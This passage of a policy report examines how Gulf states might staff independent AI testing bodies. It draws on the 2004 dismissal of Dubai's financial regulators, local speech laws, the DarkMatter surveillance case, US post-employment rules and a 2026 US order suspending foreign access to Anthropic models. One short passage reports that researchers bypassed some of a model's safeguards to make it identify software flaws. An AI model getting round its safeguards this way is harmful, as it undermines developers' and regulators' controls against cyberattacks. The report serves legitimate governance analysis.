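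### The two regulators whom Dubai dismissed

In 2002 Dubai announced that Ian Hay Davison, a former chief executive of the Lloyd's of London insurance market, would chair the regulator of a planned financial centre. Hay Davison recalled in *Dealing with Dubai* that he was approached just before Christmas 2001. Former colleagues at the Bank of England told him the project was worth a try. Phillip Thorpe, who had run a British regulator of investment firms, became chief executive of the new body, the Dubai Financial Services Authority (DFSA).

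Hay Davison and Thorpe soon had concerns about the centre's government-owned developer, the Dubai International Financial Centre (DIFC). It had chosen Union Properties to develop two of its sites, and Anis Al-Jallaf chaired both organisations. Another DIFC board member, Majid Radpay, negotiated a $260 million deal with a Swiss firm in which he held shares, according to Global Trade Review's *Doubts raised over Dubai International Financial Centre move*. Hay Davison and Thorpe objected to possible conflicts of interest and a lack of transparency, but did not claim to have found specific wrongdoing.

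Al-Jallaf and the DIFC's chief executive, Naser Nabulsi, dismissed both regulators at the end of June 2004. Zawya's *CEO of Dubai's DIFC to leave in January* (2004) reports that the dismissals came a week after the regulators complained about land awards made without a tender. Hay Davison learned of his dismissal by telephone while on holiday in France.

DIFC officials countered that the tendering was transparent and overseen by independent consultants, and that financial regulators had no business interfering in property contracts. Nabulsi said the board and the government had known about the deals. Other officials said Nabulsi and Al-Jallaf had accused Thorpe of leaking sensitive information. The government never gave an official explanation. In December the DIFC's new director-general, Omar bin Sulaiman, said there was no evidence of wrongdoing in the land awards, but admitted that how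 people saw them had hurt the centre's reputation.

The deals may well have been lawful, but the timing suggests that the complaints contributed to the dismissals, and Hay Davison said so publicly. Thorpe's alleged leak could be a separate reason, but neither Global Trade Review nor Zawya gives any evidence for it.

A federal decree that would formally establish the DFSA was still pending, and until then it reported to the DIFC. Euromoney's *Financial centre faces setback as regulators depart* explains that the two regulators had relied on the authorities' promise to treat them as if the law were already in place. Under that law, only the DFSA could have removed Thorpe. The DIFC replied that it could dismiss anyone who worked for it, because the market did not yet formally exist.

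Dubai then fixed many of the weaknesses. The DFSA became independent by law in September 2004, with guaranteed government funding and no duty to answer to the DIFC. By 2005 it had ten independent directors, only two of whom lived in Dubai, according to *Dealing with Dubai*, a reply to Hay Davison by Knott, the DFSA's new chief executive. Knott was defending his own organisation, but an international association of securities regulators had also reviewed the reforms before admitting the DFSA as an associate member. The DIFC's land business moved to another state company, which reviewed the disputed deals, and Nabulsi agreed to leave.

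Thorpe then went to Qatar's new financial regulator in 2005, according to Powerbase's *Phillip Andrew Thorpe*. So at least one Gulf government was willing to hire a foreigner who had fallen out with a neighbour.

Dubai had a strong commercial reason to make these changes. More than 30 banks had applied for licences, and many wanted a regulator their customers would respect. An AI evaluator might not get the same support. A developer may be content with a weak evaluator, particularly if a stricter one would delay its next model. Hospitals and banks that buy AI systems have more reason to want honest testing, but they would have to notice that it had become less honest.

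The UAE's AI testing lab is in some ways in the same position as the DFSA in early 2004. The Cyber Security Council governs the lab, and the launch announcement includes no rules on who may dismiss a tester. The government should put such rules into law before it hires a foreign head, because Hay Davison's case shows that a verbal assurance may offer little protection.

### The legal risks of speaking out

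Hay Davison published his story in a British magazine. A foreign evaluator living in Abu Dhabi or Riyadh would have to think about local criminal law before doing the same.

The UAE's law on rumours and cybercrime, Federal Decree-Law 34 of 2021, makes it an offence to spread false or misleading news online, or material that contradicts official announcements. As enacted, the law sets a minimum penalty of one year in prison and a fine of 100,000 dirhams (about $27,000). Both minimums double if the offence stirs up opinion against the authorities or takes place during a crisis or emergency, which would presumably include the 2026 war.

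Suppose the national lab certified a government AI agent, and an employee then published results showing that the agent leaked applicants' personal data. The results could be accurate and still contradict an official announcement. A prosecutor might never prosecute the employee for this, but a cautious employee would probably keep quiet.

Saudi Arabia's Anti-Cyber Crime Law of 2007 allows up to five years in prison for producing or sending material that harms public order, religious values, public morals or privacy. "Public order" is a broad term, and a report that a widely used state AI system is easy to attack might count as harming it.

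An employment contract that grants a right to publish would not protect anyone from prosecution, and a foreigner whose visa depends on the employer could also lose the right to stay. The two governments would need to exempt authorised evaluators by law, even when findings they reported honestly turn out to be mistaken.

### The Americans who worked for DarkMatter

In 2009 the UAE hired CyberPoint, a Baltimore contractor, to help build its cyber programmes. According to *Prosecuting Project Raven* (Van Grack and Folio, 2021), which draws on Reuters' reporting, CyberPoint had a US government licence that barred it from targeting Americans, and it employed more than a dozen former American intelligence operatives on the project.

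The project's first targets were members of Islamic State. Later targets included foreign governments, reporters and human rights activists, and the project also began to collect Americans' communications. Some staff objected and helped write a policy on handling Americans' data, but the project did not always follow it.

In late 2015 control passed to DarkMatter, an Emirati company. Some of the Americans left. CyberPoint had told those who stayed that they needed a new American licence, but neither they nor DarkMatter obtained one.

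The US Justice Department announced a settlement with three of them in September 2021. The *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* required Marc Baier to pay $750,000, Ryan Adams $600,000 and Daniel Gericke $335,000. They admitted the facts under oath, and prosecutors agreed to drop the charges after three years if the men kept to the terms. They had to give up their American security clearances and never seek new ones. They also agreed never again to work for the UAE's military, police or intelligence bodies, or for companies that carry out cyber operations for those bodies.

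Van Grack and Folio, both former Justice Department lawyers, call the settlement unusually lenient. They suggest prosecutors would have struggled to prove criminal intent, because some of the troubling work had begun under CyberPoint's licence and many other Americans had done similar things. They expected harsher treatment in later cases.

The US government objected that the three men had used skills from American service for another state. But the UAE also had reason to worry about the outcome, because the men had to answer the FBI's questions in full and hand over any relevant documents they still had. People the UAE had trusted and paid could therefore pass Emirati secrets to the American government.

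The CyberPoint case raises concerns about job descriptions as well as loyalty. An AI evaluator who can test whether a model helps attackers has skills that an intelligence service would also want. A foreign tester could join to check the safety of the government's AI agents and find the work shifting towards surveillance, as it did for CyberPoint's staff. The contract should state which work is excluded and let the tester leave with full pay if asked to do any of it.

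### American limits on later employment

Congress restricted this kind of career move in 2022. Under Title 50 of the US Code, people who leave certain sensitive intelligence posts may not do security-related work for any foreign government for 30 months, and may never do it for China, Russia, North Korea, Iran, Cuba or Syria. The UAE and Saudi Arabia are not on that list, so only the 30-month limit applies to work for them.

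The limits also cover work for companies that a foreign government controls or mainly finances. HUMAIN, which the Public Investment Fund controls, would almost certainly count as one. After the 30 months, former staff must still report such jobs every year. Deliberate violations can lead to five years in prison.

US post-employment restrictions apply only to some former officials. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Requirements for Certain Employment Activities by Former Intelligence Community Employees* tells agencies to consider, among other things, whether an intelligence post requires a top secret clearance and lasting access to especially sensitive information. Most CAISI staff would be free to take Gulf posts because CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, not an intelligence agency, but a former National Security Agency specialist might not be.

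Oversight jobs also differ in how sensitive they are. Testing whether a model could help someone attack a power grid would probably count as national security work, but checking a health ministry's chatbot for wrong answers in Arabic probably would not.

Former officials can apply for a waiver of up to five years. The directive sets a target of about 120 days for a decision, but it was written when the Director of National Intelligence made these decisions. A 2024 amendment gave them to the head of each agency, who must conclude that the job will not harm American national security. Time worked under a waiver does not count toward the 30-month restriction period. Someone who left an agency, waited six months and then worked in Abu Dhabi for two years under a waiver would have 24 months of restrictions left when the waiver expired.

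### Who would lend the evaluators

A government, a university or a developer could lend staff to a Gulf evaluator. The table shows the most likely terms for each, with direct employment for comparison, though a contract could change any of these terms.

| Lender | Who pays | Who can dismiss | What the person may see | Next job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign government | The home agency, perhaps with a refund from the host | The home agency, though the host can end the placement | The host's systems, and foreign models if the developer agrees | Back at the home agency |
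| University | The university, perhaps through a Gulf grant | The university | Mostly open models and published tests | Teaching and research |
| Developer | The developer | The developer | Its own models in depth, but probably not its rivals' | Back at the developer |
| None (direct hire) | The Gulf government | The Gulf government | Whatever the evaluator can obtain | Unknown, perhaps G42 or HUMAIN |

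A government secondee is in the best position to deliver bad news. If Abu Dhabi ended the placement, the secondee would still have a salary and a career in London or Washington, whereas Thorpe and Hay Davison had no home agency to return to. But the host would have to assume that the secondee reported home, especially about weaknesses in systems that an intelligence service might want to break into. The home government might also discourage criticism if it was negotiating an arms sale or an investment.

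The loan would also strain the lender. If AISI lent five people, it would lose almost 5% of its technical staff, and some of them might decide to stay in the Gulf. CAISI could spare even fewer.

Academics can usually return to a secure job. They also expect to publish, so they would suit work on open models such as K2 Horizon. But a university with a campus or large grants in the Gulf may be less independent than it looks. Academics would also need to work alongside security engineers.

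Developers' staff know the models best. Anthropic has promised that its technical staff will work alongside American government evaluators, and a similar arrangement could help a Gulf team with elicitation. But an OpenAI employee should not decide whether OpenAI's model is safe, and Anthropic is unlikely to want that person testing Anthropic's next model. Developers' staff should therefore explain the models and assist with the tests, but the conclusions should be written by people who don't work for a developer.

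Direct employment gives the host the most control over the work and protects unwelcome findings the least. Anwar Ali and the DarkMatter staff both worked on roughly these terms, with very different results.

### Washington's control over unreleased models

The American government showed in June 2026 that it could cut off foreign testers within hours. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable has strong safeguards for general use. Anthropic gave Mythos, which has fewer safeguards, to a small group of partners for defensive security work.

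On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop every foreign national from using either model, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order included the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply, according to HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026). The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in that time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

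The government acted after it learned that Amazon researchers had bypassed some of Fable's safeguards and made it identify software flaws. Anthropic later found that several weaker models could identify the same flaws. Officials may have been right to be cautious about a model with Mythos's abilities, but the evidence about this bypass looks weak.

AISI had helped to test Fable's safeguards before release. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the order nevertheless applied to foreigners of every nationality. AISI's British staff would therefore have needed a licence. If Britain's evaluator could lose access this way, the UAE could not expect better treatment.

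Two weeks later Commerce exempted certain trusted partners from the controls on Mythos 5, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's. Anthropic described the approved users as American organisations that operate or defend critical infrastructure. Access therefore depended more on a person's employer than on their nationality. An Indian engineer at an approved American company could use Mythos 5, but an American who worked for the Emirati lab in Abu Dhabi apparently could not. A Gulf evaluator is thus unlikely to solve the problem by hiring Americans.

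Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide the next day. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Mythos was still limited to a set of American organisations, and the company was working with the government to extend access to other partners, including foreign ones. Commerce had set conditions, and DW reports that Anthropic agreed, among other things, to look for security risks and deal with them proactively.

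The legal basis for the controls is uncertain. American rules have long treated the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's country, called a "deemed export". Lawfare considers this principle a plausible basis for the order, but Mayer Brown points out that Commerce had never before treated a model itself as controlled technology. In three published opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, Commerce had also advised that using cloud software remotely was not an export if no technology or source code changed hands. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

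Even if a court rejects such orders, developers will probably ask the US government before giving a Gulf body early access, because they have little to gain from a dispute with it. The executive order of 2 June lets developers submit new models for a voluntary government review of up to 30 days. HSF Kramer doubts that the review is voluntary in practice, since export controls may follow.

Access depends on politics as well as law. Transformer reports that the treasury secretary and the White House chief of staff pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on restoring access. A Gulf government with good connections in Washington might get access that no published rule guarantees, and could lose it just as quickly.

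### The UAE's new export status

Ten days after lifting those controls, the United States made it easier to export many sensitive goods to the UAE. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) attributes the change to the UAE's status as a major defence partner and its support for American national security interests.

The new rule moves the UAE into Country Group A:5, whose members can use the most generous exceptions to American licensing requirements. The Emirati government and approved companies are eligible for one of the main exceptions, according to Morrison Foerster's *U.S.-UAE Cooperation Deepens, as BIS Eases Export Control Restrictions on UAE*.

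Squire Patton Boggs' *US Extends EAR Enhanced Favourable Treatment to the UAE* explains that the rule widens the licence exceptions but leaves the licensing requirements in place, and that the American government must approve recipients by name. Some press reports therefore went too far in describing the goods as licence-free. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) describes a separate system for advanced computing equipment, which also requires approval for each organisation individually.

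If an Emirati evaluator, or the data centre it uses, were approved for advanced chips, the evaluator could run large open models without waiting for a licence for each chip shipment. That approval would not include permission to test closed models. The June controls covered people in every country, so a better country group would not by itself have exempted the UAE from them.

The change also shows that Washington is willing to trust named Emirati organisations with sensitive technology. The UAE could propose the same approach for models, with a short list of approved testers in one secure building. *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security* (Combs, 2026) reports that the chief executive of Core42, a G42 company, has defended the upgrade as good for AI security. Core42 has a commercial interest in the upgrade. The rule does not change Saudi Arabia's status, so an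 evaluator in Riyadh would start from a weaker position.

### What a developer would probably allow

A developer has its own reasons to refuse, even if Washington gives permission. A leak of an unreleased model's weights could expose years of its work, and attackers could use the flaws that testers find until someone fixes them. The Emirati lab would look especially risky because the council that runs it is also a developer and works closely with other technology companies.

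Developers also have reasons to agree, because Abu Dhabi is an important customer and investor. They would not have to hand over the weights, since an evaluator can test a model through an interface the developer controls.

For the next few years, a Gulf evaluator could probably get access to a closed model with its normal safeguards for a few days before launch. Access to a version that doesn't refuse requests about cyberattacks or biology is much less likely, and the US government would want a say in it. The best chance of getting it would be for a few Gulf staff to join a test on site at AISI or CAISI, though CAISI's citizenship rule shows that it is cautious about foreigners. These limits don't apply to open models such as Falcon and K2.

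### Safeguards and the objections to them

A fixed term would make it harder to punish an evaluator for a bad report. The host could appoint a foreign head for four years and allow dismissal only for listed reasons, as decided by a board whose members mostly live abroad, like the DFSA's after 2004. But a government can make the job impossible without dismissing anyone, for example by cutting the computing budget or sending no models to test. An evaluator who hopes for a second term may also soften a report in the last year of the first. A single term of five or six years would remove that temptation, but it would also mean losing an experienced person.

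A right to publish would make interference easier to see. The evaluator could release its methods and scores after a set delay, perhaps 90 days, without a minister's approval. Some results are dangerous, though, and a working attack on a bank's system should stay secret until the bank has repaired the system. Developers will also insist on removing confidential material, as Anthropic did with most of METR's best evidence. The evaluator could at least publish what kind of information it left out, who asked for the removal, and whether the missing evidence changed the conclusion. A foreign partner could keep the full version so that nobody in the Gulf could quietly alter it later.

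Limits on later jobs would discourage experts from going easy on a developer in the hope of working there. The American period of 30 months is probably too long for AI. Inside knowledge of an unreleased model loses much of its value within a year, and a tester who stopped working for that long would fall far behind. A ban of six to twelve months on joining any company whose models the person had tested seems more reasonable. It would still put off good candidates, who are already scarce, so the Gulf government should pay the experts' salaries during the ban. Enforcement abroad would be hard unless the lender agreed to the same rule. One method is in the DarkMatter settlement, which requires the three men to forfeit their pay from any banned job they take after the agreement's term.

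Joint teams would reduce dependence on any one person's loyalty. A British secondee, an academic and an Emirati engineer could each sign the report or record a disagreement, so anyone who wanted to hide a result would have to pressure all three. The Emirati would also learn from the others, as young engineers did at the nuclear regulator. But a developer or a government may clear only some members of a mixed team, as the June order barred only Anthropic's foreign employees. If the same happened in Abu Dhabi, the cleared members would run the tests alone, and the Emiratis would have to accept conclusions they could not check.
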